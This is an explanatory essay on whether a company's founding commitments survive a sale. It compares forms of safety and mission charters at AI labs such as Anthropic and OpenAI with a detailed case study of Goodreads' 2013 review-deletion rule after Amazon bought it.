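# Do founding safety charters survive acquisition? Goodreads after Amazon, and the case of the AI labs

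## What is a founding charter, and what would it mean for one to survive a sale?

A founding charter is a company's early statement of what it will and will not do, whether or not the statement is legally binding. If a larger firm later buys the company, the promise may or may not hold. Goodreads, a book-review website, is a small example. Amazon announced in March 2013 that it would buy the site, and within six months Goodreads began deleting reviews of a kind it had previously allowed. Artificial intelligence (AI) labs have since made promises about safety and the good of humanity, with far more at stake. Larger firms have bought some of those labs, invested in others and hired away the staff of a few.

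The word "charter" has two meanings. In law, a company's charter is its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates the company and fixes who holds which powers inside it. Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, uses the word this way in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, where it reports amending its "corporate charter" to create a new kind of share. OpenAI's Charter is a public page of principles, and publishing such a page does not make it part of the certificate. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the Charter's mission for the company, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", and its definition of such intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A founding charter in the broad sense may be either document, or something looser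 than both.

### The forms a promise can take

The loosest form of founding charter is a founder's remark. When the chief executive of Goodreads warned against going down "a censorship road", members learned what the person in charge thought at the time. Such a remark does not bind the founder's successors, and if the founder leaves after a sale, the company loses the person who held that view.

A published policy is more definite. It may be a set of content rules, a mission statement or, at an AI lab, a frontier safety policy, which sets out the tests and safeguards required before the lab trains or releases stronger models. Outsiders can quote a policy back at the company, but the people who wrote it can usually rewrite it. Variant's *AI Governance*, an essay from an investment fund, notes that a board acting alone can change a values page or a policy. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential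 Opacity* (2026) is harsher about the voluntary commitments that labs gave at the White House in 2023 and at the later Seoul summit on AI safety. It argues that the labs decided what safety meant, judged whether they had met their own standards and revised the commitments alone, without having to justify themselves to any forum. Mission statements may also count for little when a company is sold. According to *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders under the Bus* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo, 2023), Twitter's leaders set aside the mission and core values they had professed for years when they negotiated the company's sale to Elon Musk.

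A merger covenant is a promise written into the contract of sale, and only those the contract names can enforce it. Its clear advantage over a policy is that the buyer has signed it, but it is hard to get anyone to ask for one. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2020) examines 105 purchases of public companies by private equity firms between 2000 and 2019, all in US states that allowed directors to weigh the interests of workers, customers and others when selling. In 95% of the deals, the sellers negotiated no limit on the buyer's freedom to fire employees, and in the rest the employees had no power to enforce the limit. A very small minority of buyers pledged to keep a headquarters in place or continue some local philanthropy, but the pledges were vague and gave no rights to the people who stood to benefit.

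The three scholars favour an explanation based on incentives. Directors and executives gain when the price goes up, and a promise that will cost the buyer money may lower it. Their sample contains ordinary public companies, not AI labs, and a founder who cares more about a mission than about the price may well bargain harder for such a promise. A covenant can also create a body to oversee a promise. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes how Unilever, when it bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, agreed to set up a board with independent directors to guard the company's social mission.

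A clause in the certificate of incorporation comes next. The usual form is the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. *Private Ordering in Social Enterprise* notes that a Delaware PBC must name a specific benefit in its charter, which in law means the certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's certificate names the responsible development and upkeep of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Not every lab is a PBC. The Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) lists Google DeepMind and Meta as plain for-profit companies.

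*Incorporating Purpose* argues that social aims need a legal commitment of this kind above all when shareholders change. The PBC is also exposed then, because shareholders elect the directors and can vote to alter the purpose. Variant cites a 2024 study by Jens Dammann, which found that only four of the nineteen PBCs then trading on US markets required more than an ordinary majority to weaken the stated mission. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) considers the extreme case, in which a parent company is a benefit corporation's only shareholder. The purpose clause can stay unchanged, but the shareholders who might have complained that the directors were neglecting it have sold their shares, and the parent has a reason to neglect it.

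A special share class is a way round this problem. Its shares carry particular powers, such as electing directors or vetoing changes, whatever their economic value. If a buyer acquires all the ordinary shares, the holders of the special shares still have those powers. *Golden Shares and Social Enterprise* (Thomas, 2023) analyses a "golden share" model in which managers get all the votes, investors get all the economic rights, and an independent foundation gets a veto over critical matters. Anthropic's Class T shares carry almost no financial claim and work by election instead of veto. Their holders choose one of five directors at first and eventually three, a majority, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised the company on the design.

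Who holds these powers matters as much as the powers themselves. Under nonprofit control, a charity appoints and removes a business's directors. OpenAI has had this kind of arrangement since it created a for-profit arm in 2019. A purpose trust, which serves a stated aim rather than named beneficiaries, can play a similar role. Cooley GO's *Purpose Trusts and Super Voting Stock for Mission-Driven Companies*, a law firm's guide, describes such a trust as typically owning either a block of voting stock or a golden share. A charity or trust that does not profit from a sale is harder to tempt than founders or investors.

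Fried and Reiter call people who can override investors to protect a company's mission "mission guardians", and describe them as "agents without principals", meaning that they may answer to nobody. The usual worry is that guardians will give in to commercial pressure. Fried and Reiter add the opposite worry, that guardians may act rashly, hurting investors and setting back their own cause. They base this on two companies, which is thin evidence for a general rule. Still, they usefully distinguish "fully insulated" guardians, whom investors cannot remove, from "partly insulated" ones, whom a large enough majority of investors can. Partly insulated guardians would delay a buyer who can gather the votes to remove them, more than block the buyer.

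The last form is an undertaking to a regulator, a promise that a company makes to a public authority, often so that the authority will let a transaction proceed. OpenAI gave 20 of them before its recapitalisation of October 2025, which changed who owns the company and on what terms. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the original plan, reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware recorded these concessions in memoranda before agreeing not to object. The group also reports that OpenAI's nonprofit kept the power to halt the release of a model. This form ranks highest because a buyer who can replace a board and buy out shareholders still cannot buy the attorney general's office that enforces the promise. However, the office may lose interest or pass to someone with other priorities.

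The order is rough, because a narrow covenant with a named enforcer may hold better than a purpose clause so vague that no fact could show a breach. Vetoes also vary in strength. Variant observes that a right to block a model's release can stop it, whereas a right to be consulted lets the board listen and go ahead anyway. Companies also combine forms. Anthropic has a purpose in its certificate, a special share class to protect it, and a purpose trust to hold the shares. How far the law backs each form is a separate matter that depends heavily on who has standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court.

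### The events that test it

An acquisition, the purchase of a whole company, is the clearest test of a founding charter because the buyer can appoint the board and replace any director who objects. The buyer can then abandon any earlier remark or policy unless someone else holds a right that prevents it.

When sister companies merge, their owner already controls both, so nobody new gains power over either board. But the smaller company's board may disappear, along with any committee or policy attached to it, because the combined firm needs only one set.

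In a licence-and-hire deal, commonly called a "reverse acquihire", the buyer hires a lab's key staff and licenses its technology but does not buy the company. Fridman (2026), in *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger*, explains that the founders and engineers resign together, and the larger firm hires them at once and pays the remaining shell for a non-exclusive licence. Microsoft set the pattern in 2024 when it hired nearly all of the roughly seventy employees of a lab called Inflection. The buyer gains no seat on the lab's board and does not need one. That board still governs the company and may appoint new managers and choose a new direction, but the people to whom the charter mattered now work under the buyer's board, which never adopted it. Haekens (2026), in *Reverse Acquihires in AI*, writes that the larger firm takes most of the start-up's value without becoming its owner.

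A minority investor buys part of a company without gaining formal control, often alongside a supply or cloud-computing contract. The board formally stays in place, but the investor can gain varying degrees of influence. The UK competition regulator, the CMA, distinguishes three levels in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025): the ability to influence a company's policy materially, the ability to control that policy in fact, and full legal control. It found no "bright line" between the lower two. Microsoft had by then invested over $13 billion in OpenAI and had no right to appoint a director. The CMA still concluded that Microsoft had a high level of material influence, after considering its investment, its supply of computing power and its rights to OpenAI's technology.

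Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found similar forms of influence in the partnerships that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had made with OpenAI and Anthropic. At least one investor had a right to be consulted, and at least one received advance notice of important decisions. The labs had committed to spend billions of dollars on their investors' cloud services. In at least one partnership, the lab effectively could not release a new model on its own before launching it on its partner's cloud. That term affects the timing of releases, which a safety charter is likely to cover, and the partner did not need a vote on the board to get it.

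In a public listing, a company sells shares on a stock exchange, and whoever buys them gains a say in electing directors. Founders can keep control of those elections by holding a class of shares with extra votes, as the founders of Ben & Jerry's did after their company first sold shares to the public in 1984. The charter then depends on the founders, whereas without such a class it depends on whoever buys the shares, and the company is exposed to a later takeover.

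### Three tests of survival

Whether a charter has survived one of these events depends on whether its wording remains, whether the practice it describes continues, and whether someone independent can still enforce it.

A charter's wording can survive a sale even when the practice it describes and the power to enforce it do not. In an invented example, a lab called Alder promises to release no model until "an outside panel" has tested it, and gives the panel a special share with a veto over releases. A larger firm offers to buy Alder on condition that the panel gives up the share, and the panel agrees. Two years later the promise is still on Alder's website, word for word, but the panel now consists of three of the buyer's employees, who technically count as outsiders because they don't work for Alder itself. They receive each model the evening before its release and have never asked for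 a delay. Nobody does the testing that the promise was meant to secure, and the former panel members can criticize a release publicly but can no longer block it.

Wording is the easiest of the three to check, because anyone can compare an old page with a new one, and for the same reason it proves the least. Practice takes longer to judge and often depends on facts that only insiders have. A promise never to release an unsafe model, for example, is not tested much until keeping it would mean giving up a launch. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* suggests that practice can slip while the structures meant to protect it stay in place. It reads the return of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, days after the nonprofit's board fired him in 2023, as a sign that the company may already have drifted substantially from its first commitments. The enforcer must be someone the buyer cannot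 dismiss or overrule, with the information to spot a breach and the power to act on it. A charter without such an enforcer can still be kept if the new owner agrees with it, but it then depends on that owner's goodwill, and the next owner may not agree.

### Change after a sale and change because of it

A company may break a promise after a sale for reasons unrelated to the sale. To isolate the sale's effect, we would have to compare what the company did with what it would have done under its old owners, which nobody can observe directly. Growing companies run into lawsuits, abusive users and regulators whether or not anyone buys them. At AI labs, competition is another obvious explanation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that when one lab weakens its standards, the others face market incentives to follow, and independent labs face that pressure too.

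Companies that get sold are also not a random sample. Some sell because they are running out of money. Haekens argues that buying a start-up for its staff does not harm competition if the start-up would otherwise have gone into liquidation. Similar reasoning applies to charters, because a company that went bankrupt would not have kept its promises either. And a founder who has already lost faith in a promise may be more willing to sell, in which case the loss of faith led to the sale.

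To judge whether a sale caused a change, it helps to know who made the decision, whether planning began before the talks with the buyer, whether the buyer gained from the change, and whether similar companies that stayed independent did the same. Timing alone is weak evidence, because a change that comes soon after a sale may have been planned for years, and a buyer who means to drop a promise may wait until the founders have left and the press has lost interest.

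## What had Goodreads promised, and what did it change after Amazon bought it?

Goodreads members can rate and review books and record what they read on "shelves", which are lists they name themselves. A review normally appears on both the member's profile and the book's page. The difference between the two was central to the 2013 dispute. Goodreads staff had told members, in a discussion thread rather than anything like a formal charter, that a review about an author's conduct might be removed from the book's page but would stay on the member's profile.

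### What staff had said about deleting reviews

Otis Chandler, the site's co-founder and chief executive, gave the warning about "a censorship road" in a different conversation, a thread about disabling ratings and reviews of books before their publication date. G.R. Reader's *Off-Topic* (2013), a protest book that members compiled under a joint pseudonym, reprints his comment without a date, so it is unclear how long before the deletions he wrote it. Chandler agreed it was a shame that some books had to suffer clearly invalid ratings, but he saw no way to prevent it. He hoped members would appreciate that "if we just start deleting ratings whenever we feel like it", the site would have gone down "a censorship road that doesn't take us to a good place". He was also happy to list books that authors were still writing, though he thought Goodreads would need to remove any that nobody seriously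 meant to finish.

Chandler's sentence gives a reason for leaving some star ratings alone, which is far less than a promise about reviews. He objected to deleting ratings at whim, so Goodreads could still delete them under a rule. *Off-Topic* prints the sentence at the front of the book, after quotations from Nietzsche and Montaigne, where it can pass for a general principle even though it mentions only ratings. The thread it came from appears much later, in the chapter that analyses the deletions.

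Patrick Brown, the community manager, made a firmer commitment in July 2012. Goodreads had begun notifying members when staff hid one of their reviews, and a member called Ridley opened a thread to ask why. Brown replied that members could express whatever opinions they liked in reviews. "They'll always be shown on your profile and be on your shelves," he wrote, but the book's page was "ours to curate". Buried by Books' *Goodreads Steps in It* (2012) reproduced the comment on 25 July. Staff had hidden Ridley's review because it was about the author and not the book, and Goodreads would later delete reviews of that kind. Book Riot's *What Do You Think of the New Goodreads Review Policy?* preserves another reply, in which Brown wrote that posting about an author's conduct was fine and that "we certainly aren't going to delete those reviews".

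Of the staff comments that members preserved, these come closest to a promise that Goodreads later broke. They are about the kind of review at issue, and one contains the word "always". But Brown was only an employee explaining current policy in a comment thread.

Accounts differ on how long the policy had existed. Brown insisted that it was not new and that Goodreads had curated its book pages from the start. The blogger at Buried by Books was sceptical, knowing of no earlier case of a hidden review. Steph, a contributor to *Off-Topic*, remembers harsher treatment. In November 2011, Steph and others posted reviews attacking a self-published author who had advocated violence against women who wrote a certain type of fan fiction. Goodreads deleted the reviews after the author flagged them. Steph concedes that one of them, a sentence or two long, was inappropriate. Brown said that staff at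 that time judged each case in context. Reviews discussing the novelist Orson Scott Card's public statements would probably stay up, but unfounded allegations were "a different story". Staff had removed reviews by people who refused to read a book because its author had been mean to a friend on Goodreads.

"Removed" is ambiguous here, because Goodreads also used the word for reviews it took off the book's page but left on the reviewer's profile. If Steph's memory is right, however, Goodreads was already deleting some reviews about authors' conduct well before Amazon bought it, and Brown's assurance of July 2012 made the policy gentler. In that case, the assurance lasted only about fourteen months before Goodreads withdrew it. Steph also recalls that Goodreads might hide or delete a review over an offhand remark but generally left a "do not read" shelf alone.

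### What members heard at the sale

On 28 March 2013 Amazon (2013) announced an agreement to buy Goodreads, which then had more than 16 million members and 23 million reviews. *Off-Topic* wrongly dates the announcement to May, but Chandler (2013) told members about the deal on 28 March in *Exciting News About Goodreads*. The two companies expected to complete the deal in the second quarter of the year.

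Chandler's post assured members that Amazon supported Goodreads in growing "as an independent entity, under the Goodreads brand and with our unique culture". It also said that the team was not going away, that members would keep everything they loved about the site, and that "your reviews and ratings will remain here on Goodreads". He repeated the point about reviews in a letter, printed by Publishers Weekly, to the volunteer "librarians" who maintain the site's catalogue. He also told the magazine that Goodreads would be "an independently controlled subsidiary" and would keep "full control of editorial content and the recommendations". According to Best Books on Kindle, he said in the site's feedback group that there were no plans to change the Goodreads experience.

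Many members worried that Amazon would claim ownership of their reviews or copy them to its own site, and Chandler had not decided whether to merge the two sites' reviews, according to TeleRead's summary of another interview. The statement that reviews would "remain here" can be read as a response to that worry. It can also be read at face value, as a promise that reviews would stay up, so a member who lost some of them six months later had reason to feel deceived.

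The assurance about editorial control gave such a member less protection. It concerned who would run the site, and it protected Goodreads' managers from Amazon. Those managers could still tighten the rules on reviews without breaking it.

Neither Chandler's post nor Amazon's press release mentioned the rules on what staff could hide or delete. Neither specified how long the assurances would hold or who could enforce them. Amazon did not disclose the terms of the purchase, so members could not check whether the contract contained a covenant about reviews.

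Some members noticed the gap at once. Publishers Lunch reported that many wondered whether Amazon's policy on acceptable reviews would carry over to Goodreads. In the forty-fifth comment under Chandler's post, a member named karen called Amazon overcautious with reviews and asked, "will you at least tell us before you delete our reviews??"

Chandler's later assurances did not address that question. On 13 April, in The Kindle Chronicles' podcast *TKC 245 Otis Chandler* (2013), he said that Goodreads would stay open to people who read on any device. In May, according to a member quoted in The Daily Dot's *Stay positive, or else* (2013), he wrote that "we will always err on the side of readers", a friendly assurance that did not specify which reviews were safe.

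### The rule of 20 September 2013

Kara Erickson, the director of customer care, announced the new rule on Friday 20 September, just under six months after the news of the sale. She posted it in a feedback group that many members did not belong to, as All About Romance's *Pondering Reviews, Community* complained. Michelle, the Bookshelf Stalker (2013), a member who was thinking of leaving over the rule, pasted her full announcement into a comment the same day. Erickson described the old rule and the new one in consecutive sentences.

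| Content | Before 20 September 2013 | From 20 September 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Review written mainly about an author's behaviour | Hidden from the book's page, kept on the member's profile | Deleted from the site |
| Shelf or list about an author's behaviour | Generally left alone | Deleted from the site |
| Comment on the author that is relevant to the book | Allowed | Allowed |

Goodreads still penalized reviews written "primarily to talk about author behavior", but it now deleted them instead of hiding them. It also extended the rule to shelves and lists. Deleting reviews contradicts Brown's statement that reviews would always be shown on the member's profile.

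Erickson presented all this as continuity. She wrote that the site had always held that "Reviews should be about the book" and that members must not harass or threaten each other. These principles were not changing, she said, and Goodreads had only found better ways to enforce them. The wording of the principle about reviews did stay the same, but Goodreads now treated reviews that broke it differently. Cader (2013), in *Goodreads Creates Controversy*, called this "corporate double-speak". He also criticized the company's claim to have deleted no "book reviews", which assumed that a review of an author is not a review of a book.

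Some cases were easy to classify. Cader reported that staff would delete a shelf called "author-is-a-jerk" but keep one called "not-interested". Reviews of Card's books were harder. Under the standard Brown had described earlier, a review about Card's public statements would probably have stayed. Emma Sea, another contributor to *Off-Topic*, reports that after the announcement Goodreads deleted a member's review of a Card book because it focused on Card's opposition to gay marriage. Yet Paul Bryant, who had also denounced Card's opinions, soon cited his own review as one that the rule should have removed but had not.

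The rule affected a very small share of reviews. Erickson said that members posted more than 30,000 new reviews a day and that 99.99% of them were within the guidelines, which would leave about three a day that were not. So the rule mattered to most members mainly because it might later be extended to cover more of what they wrote.

### What Goodreads deleted

Staff began deleting reviews and shelves before the announcement went up, without warning the members affected. Goodreads said there were 21 of them. Most of what is known about the deleted material comes from Ceridwen Christensen, a member in Minneapolis, who set out to find all 21 and ask for the emails Goodreads had sent them listing their deleted reviews.

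Christensen was already Goodreads friends with two of them and found six more through the feedback thread and word of mouth. Appeals on Goodreads, Tumblr, Twitter and the rival site BookLikes brought in another four. Christensen left out a second round of notices, which Goodreads sent with a warning and which mostly listed shelves instead of individual reviews. *Off-Topic* presents the results.

The 12 members' lists contained 377 reviews, an average of about 31 each, but three people accounted for 277 of them, having lost 129, 76 and 72. Half of the 12 had lost ten or fewer. Another member, called Ridley, had lost 36 and was very probably the person Brown had given his assurance to the year before.

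The reviews were of books by 174 authors. Only 37 of these authors appeared on more than one member's list, but they accounted for 240 of the reviews, or 64%. Most of the 37 had published their own books. The other 137 authors had exactly one review each.

The total of 377 is a minimum, since nine of the affected members are missing, and the 12 who came forward were those whom an opponent of the policy could reach through friends and social media. The count of reviews is fairly reliable because it comes from Goodreads' own emails. The count of authors is less reliable because the emails gave only titles, so Christensen had to infer who had written each book and then ask the members to correct the guesses. Some could not remember which of the many books called *Inhale* or *Truth* they had decided not to read. Goodreads had also deleted the text of the reviews, so Christensen had to rely on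 what the members remembered of it.

By their account, most of the 377 reviews had no rating, and most had no text. The member who lost 129 said that none of them had contained any text. That member had shelved the books and posted links or screenshots about the authors in the comments underneath. Another member had kept such details in the comments since Goodreads first objected to them in reviews. So when Goodreads deleted a review, it often deleted a discussion between several people, some of whom received no email about it.

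The discussions included complaints about both authors and books. Authors had insulted reviewers, published their personal details, spammed bloggers or used fake accounts to raise their own ratings. Some had made racist or homophobic statements, and one had been convicted of possessing child pornography. Members had shelved some books because they believed them to be plagiarised, others because they were reworked fan fiction, and a few just because they looked bad. If these descriptions are accurate, Goodreads deleted some material that its own rule allowed.

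Christensen thought the concentration of deletions on three people looked "incredibly personal" and found no consistent standard behind them. The evidence for inconsistency is stronger than the evidence for targeting. Someone who keeps a long shelf of authors to avoid will lose far more than someone with a single angry review, even if staff apply the rule evenly. We would need to know how many similar shelves staff saw and left alone to show that they had singled anyone out, and Christensen's lists contain only deletions. Staff did read intentions into shelf names, though. When members asked what shelves called "taa" and "icy-hex" had to do with authors' behaviour, Erickson replied that staff looked at how a member used a shelf and were "confident" about the ones they had deleted.

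### Concessions and protest

Goodreads soon apologised for how it had acted, but not for the rule. Erickson added to the original post that the company should "absolutely" have told people before deleting anything, and apologised to the 21 members for "jumping the gun". By 25 September, Goodreads was giving 48 hours' notice before deleting reviews or shelves, according to Kris (2013), a member who summarised the affair for friends. This was roughly what karen had asked for in March.

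Goodreads made a second concession in an undated email to the affected members, which *Off-Topic* reprints. It had found that it could recover the deleted reviews from backup servers and would email them to the members who wrote them for their "personal records", but anything that broke the guidelines still could not go back on the site. Goodreads also admitted a mistake. In a deletion notice, it had given a shelf called "due-to-author" as an example of content focused on authors' behaviour, but it now decided that the name was within the guidelines. The staff who applied the rule had evidently not settled what it meant. Under Goodreads' current *Rating and Review Guidelines*, members' reviews stay on their profiles by default, and the company removes content only in "specific, limited situations".

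Members meanwhile tested the rule by breaking it. Mike Reynolds posted a two-sentence review of *Mein Kampf* in which he insulted Hitler and declined to read the book. The Washington Post reprinted it on 23 September, and Goodreads let it stand. A similar review of Mao's *Quotations* disappeared. Manny Rayner explained at length why he refused to read the Holocaust denier David Irving, and that review survived. Simon Evnine, a professor of philosophy, praised an author instead. He reviewed a technical book by Rayner, which he had not read, by inventing a touching story about Rayner's kindness, and Goodreads left that review up too.

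Goodreads said it deleted the Mao review because the review was "potentially off-topic", and it used the same phrase for other protest reviews. This went further than the announcement of 20 September, which had said that reviews should be about the book but had announced new deletions only for content about authors. Rayner argues in *Off-Topic* that the reason was a pretext, because Goodreads had always been full of off-topic reviews, including many of its funniest, and staff were targeting the ones that criticised them.

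Rayner has a point, although the cases are less clear than he suggests. The Mao review said outright that it would not be about the book. Goodreads removed Bryant's review of a logic textbook because it was really about the new rule, and he admitted that the site was "quite right" to call it off-topic. He then posted a review comparing the first lines of ten novels, which he labelled completely off-topic, and nobody removed it. That fits Rayner's theory, since the second review was mostly harmless fun. But Bryant's notice said that other members had flagged his first review, and a system that examines only what people flag will produce uneven results even if the staff don't want to silence critics.

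Goodreads' response to a joke by the novelist Arthur Graham is harder to explain this way. Graham added an imaginary book to the catalogue, *The Great Goodreads Censorship Debacle* by "G.R. McGoodreader", and dozens of members reviewed it, many of them by insulting the management. Two days later Goodreads deleted the book, the reviews, the comments and the author's page. This removed a large collection of complaints at once, though a site that catalogues books has an ordinary reason to delete one that does not exist. Members were already reposting deleted reviews in at least two copies each, a tactic they named after the Hydra, and the loss of Graham's page prompted their most ambitious attempt to preserve what had been deleted, *Off-Topic* itself.

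Members could only protest, because Goodreads' terms of use, as Rayner describes them, gave them no recourse if they disputed the rules, and no outside body had agreed to hold the company to what Brown had written. Some deleted their accounts or moved to BookLikes. Others joined Rayner in collecting protest reviews, essays and farewell letters for *Off-Topic*, which went to press on 1 November 2013. A second edition four weeks later removed the names of some self-published authors after critics accused the compilers of a vendetta. Goodreads gave the book its own page. According to an update on Goodreads, at least 60 apparently fake accounts attacked the book with one-star ratings, and the company deleted the accounts used in the campaign.

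## Did the sale to Amazon cause the change at Goodreads?

The sale probably did not cause the change on its own, though nobody outside the two companies can be sure. No known document or former employee attributes the rule of September 2013 to Amazon. People who blamed Amazon inferred its role from the date of the rule and the company's interest in selling books. The main rival explanation is a quarrel between authors and reviewers that had begun before the sale.

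### Why members suspected Amazon

Members had predicted something like the rule. The day after the announcement, the Los Angeles Times reported fears that Amazon would censor reviews under its own "much stricter" guidelines (*Amazon’s purchase of Goodreads panned -- on Goodreads*, 2013). A member, Becky, asked whether reviews that Goodreads had allowed would now be removed under Amazon's terms. A company spokesman replied in the forum that "we have no plans to change how we handle reviews" and that Goodreads did not expect to switch to Amazon's policy.

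That was a more direct assurance about the review rules than anything in Chandler's post about the sale, and it held for less than six months. But it was carefully worded to cover only the company's plans in March, so it could have been true even if the company made new plans by September.

Amazon also had a motive. Locus' *Goodreads Review Deletion Policy Creates a Stir* quoted the author Phi Tran, who pointed out that Amazon profits from selling books and that negative reviews do not sell them, but said it was "unclear" whether Amazon was dictating the decision. All About Romance described a tension between reviewing and marketing, and noted that Amazon had deleted reviews on its own site without warning. The Daily Dot mentioned pressure on Goodreads to drive sales to Amazon. None of the three cited anyone inside Amazon or Goodreads.

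If Amazon wanted to sell more books, the rule was a poor way to do it. Members could still give a book one star and call it terrible. Most of the deleted reviews that Christensen traced had no rating, so deleting them didn't change the books' average ratings. Christensen complains in *Off-Topic* that some were of books by authors Goodreads had banned.

Keeping authors happy is a more plausible commercial motive. Most of the authors who appeared on several members' deletion lists were self-published, and Goodreads sells advertising and giveaways to such authors. LitReactor's *Goodreads* (2021), a column by Peter Derk, calls heavy use by authors the site's "hidden, secret backbone". But Goodreads would have wanted their business under any owner.

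### The quarrel between authors and reviewers

*Off-Topic* attributes the rule to both the sale and the way the press covered a quarrel between authors and reviewers. Steph's essay in the book gives far more space to the quarrel. In January 2012 several authors clashed with people who had reviewed them. Relations were worst in young-adult fiction, where authors and readers used the same social media. "Do not read" shelves became more popular, and authors complained that "non-reviews" about their conduct were filling their books' Goodreads pages. Goodreads responded by hiding such reviews, which Steph thought was a fair compromise.

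Hiding did not end the quarrel. Authors angry about negative feedback started a campaign called Stop the Goodreads Bullies, and according to Christensen, its website at first published reviewers' personal details. In August 2013, an author withdrew a first book before publication, alleging rape threats from people on Goodreads. Outlets including Salon and The Washington Post covered the story. The author later retracted some of the claims, as All About Romance noted, but by then the coverage had made Goodreads look like a dangerous place for writers. Goodreads announced its rule about a month later.

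Steph believed that this coverage had "a direct effect" on the new policy. That is a member's guess, but it deserves some weight. Steph disliked both the rule and the sale and could easily have blamed Amazon for everything, but thought the site had been getting worse for readers before Amazon bought it.

Goodreads was also growing quickly. It had 16 million members when Amazon announced the purchase and more than 18 million when Chandler spoke to Good e-Reader after the sale. Christensen gave a figure of 20 million that autumn. Judging each review in context, as Brown had described, gets harder as membership grows. Chandler was still chief executive, and Erickson, who announced the rule, worked for Goodreads. This makes it less likely that Amazon wrote the rule, but Amazon could by then replace both of them, so their presence does not show that they decided freely.

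### Three explanations

Amazon may have ordered the rule. Goodreads' managers may have guessed that Amazon would want it and introduced it without being asked. Or they might have introduced such a rule whoever owned the site.

The best evidence that Amazon ordered the change would be the instruction itself, or a former employee who remembered it. It would also help if the new rule copied Amazon's own, or if Amazon had imposed the same rule on Shelfari, another book site it owned. No such evidence has surfaced, but its absence is only weak evidence against an order, because companies seldom publish such instructions and departing staff may have promised not to discuss them. Kristi Coulter, a former Amazon employee, did criticise Goodreads in 2023, but the remark that Publishers Weekly reprinted was about the site's design, which lets people review a book without buying it. Goodreads already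 worked that way before the sale.

If Goodreads' managers were anticipating Amazon's wishes, Amazon may never have needed to give them instructions. Evidence for this explanation would include internal messages about how Amazon might react, bonuses that depended on pleasing Amazon, or a cluster of changes that favoured selling books and all began after talks with Amazon started. Steph did notice Goodreads shifting its focus from readers to marketing for authors, but thought the shift had started earlier.

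The managers might conceivably have been tidying up the site for a buyer in 2012, but Amazon would have been an odd buyer to expect. The two companies had fallen out over the book data that Amazon supplied, and volunteers had spent long hours replacing it. Some of them were pleased to see Goodreads defy Amazon.

Some evidence suggests that Goodreads would have adopted the rule without the sale. It had already been hiding the same kind of review for at least a year. Erickson also described the first deletions as action on items "that were flagged", so the staff seem to have been working through complaints. A draft of the rule from before the sale talks would be the best evidence, but none is public.

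This last explanation fits the evidence best. Still, it explains the move to a tougher rule better than it explains the choice of this particular rule. An independent Goodreads might have only hidden the shelves, or warned people before deleting anything. The managers may have been harsher because they had Amazon in mind, and the public evidence cannot rule that out.

### A book site that kept its independence

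LibraryThing, a rival site for cataloguing books, is the obvious comparison because its owners did not sell it. Amazon gained an indirect stake when it bought AbeBooks, LibraryThing's first minority investor, but the founders' side kept a majority. A member writing in Book Riot's *Amazon and Goodreads* said that "nothing has really changed over there".

LibraryThing did not face the same pressure. Authors had never bothered the same member there but did so daily on Goodreads. LitReactor describes LibraryThing as more for cataloguing than for discussion. So even if LibraryThing left its rules alone, this would not show that an independent Goodreads would have done the same. A quiet, independent site that adopted a similar rule in 2013 would be a more useful comparison, because it would then be hard to blame Amazon for the rule at Goodreads.

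Some members feared censorship, but Tim Spalding, LibraryThing's founder, expected Goodreads to slow down. He called the sale "GOOD NEWS" and wrote that start-ups slow down "or worse" when larger firms buy them, and that Shelfari had "just languished" under Amazon. He also told Library Journal, in *Goodreads Acquisition Presents Opportunity for LibraryThing*, that independence had made Goodreads a natural ally of publishers wary of consolidation. Spalding's forecast deserves some suspicion because he was a competitor who stood to gain from unhappy Goodreads members, but it has held up well.

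### What members thought they were owed

Scholars have been more interested in how members understood the sale than in who wrote the rule. In *Negotiating ownership and agency in social media*, Albrechtslund (2017) studied in depth the discussions that followed the sale. Many people threatened to stop contributing, which Albrechtslund interprets as bargaining over what the site should be. In Albrechtslund's account, Goodreads' success depends on its users continuing to see themselves as a community.

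Forum discussions are good evidence of what committed members believed, but not of how many others agreed, since people without complaints rarely join them. The study does help explain why so many suspected Amazon in September. They had spent the spring arguing over whether the site belonged to its owner or to the people who filled it with reviews, and were unhappy when the deletions suggested it belonged to the owner. A commenter at All About Romance similarly argued that the site was not just Goodreads' because members had built the catalogue without pay.

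Others objected to Amazon's use of what members had written. Gibson's, an independent bookshop in New Hampshire, protested in a letter reprinted in *Off-Topic* that Amazon had bought Goodreads to mine readers' data. *The Goodreads Classics* (2021), a computational study of readers' reviews, calls the site's data a boon for both literary criticism and corporations. These are reasons to worry about Amazon, but they do not show who decided to delete reviews.

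### The rules since 2013

Goodreads still restricts reviews that stray from the book, but less strictly. Its rules as of late 2025, which Goodreads filed with California's attorney general, cover reviews "motivated by commentary that is irrelevant to the contents of the book". Goodreads may delete such a review or limit it to the reviewer's profile, where it would have stayed before September 2013.

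In other respects the rules have become stricter. They now also cover star ratings, the subject of Chandler's warning about "a censorship road", and members may not rate a book they have not tried to read. Goodreads can also remove any rating or review "for any reason". Amazon's influence is plain in one requirement, that anyone who uses Goodreads must also accept Amazon's conditions of use.

By 2023 Goodreads had begun to act against ratings, after a dispute much like the one ten years earlier. That June the novelist Elizabeth Gilbert withdrew a forthcoming book set in Russia. More than 500 people had attacked the unpublished book with one-star ratings and hostile comments, a tactic called "review bombing". On 30 October, according to Publishers Weekly, Goodreads told members that it could now temporarily stop new ratings and reviews of a book during "unusual activity", and that it was removing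 some already posted. PEN America, which defends free expression, praised the move.

Both times, Goodreads announced tougher measures after the press reported that an author had withdrawn a book. That fits the view that public disputes drive its rules, but does not prove it, because Amazon owned the site each time and Goodreads said it had introduced the 2023 limits "earlier this year", possibly before Gilbert's case.

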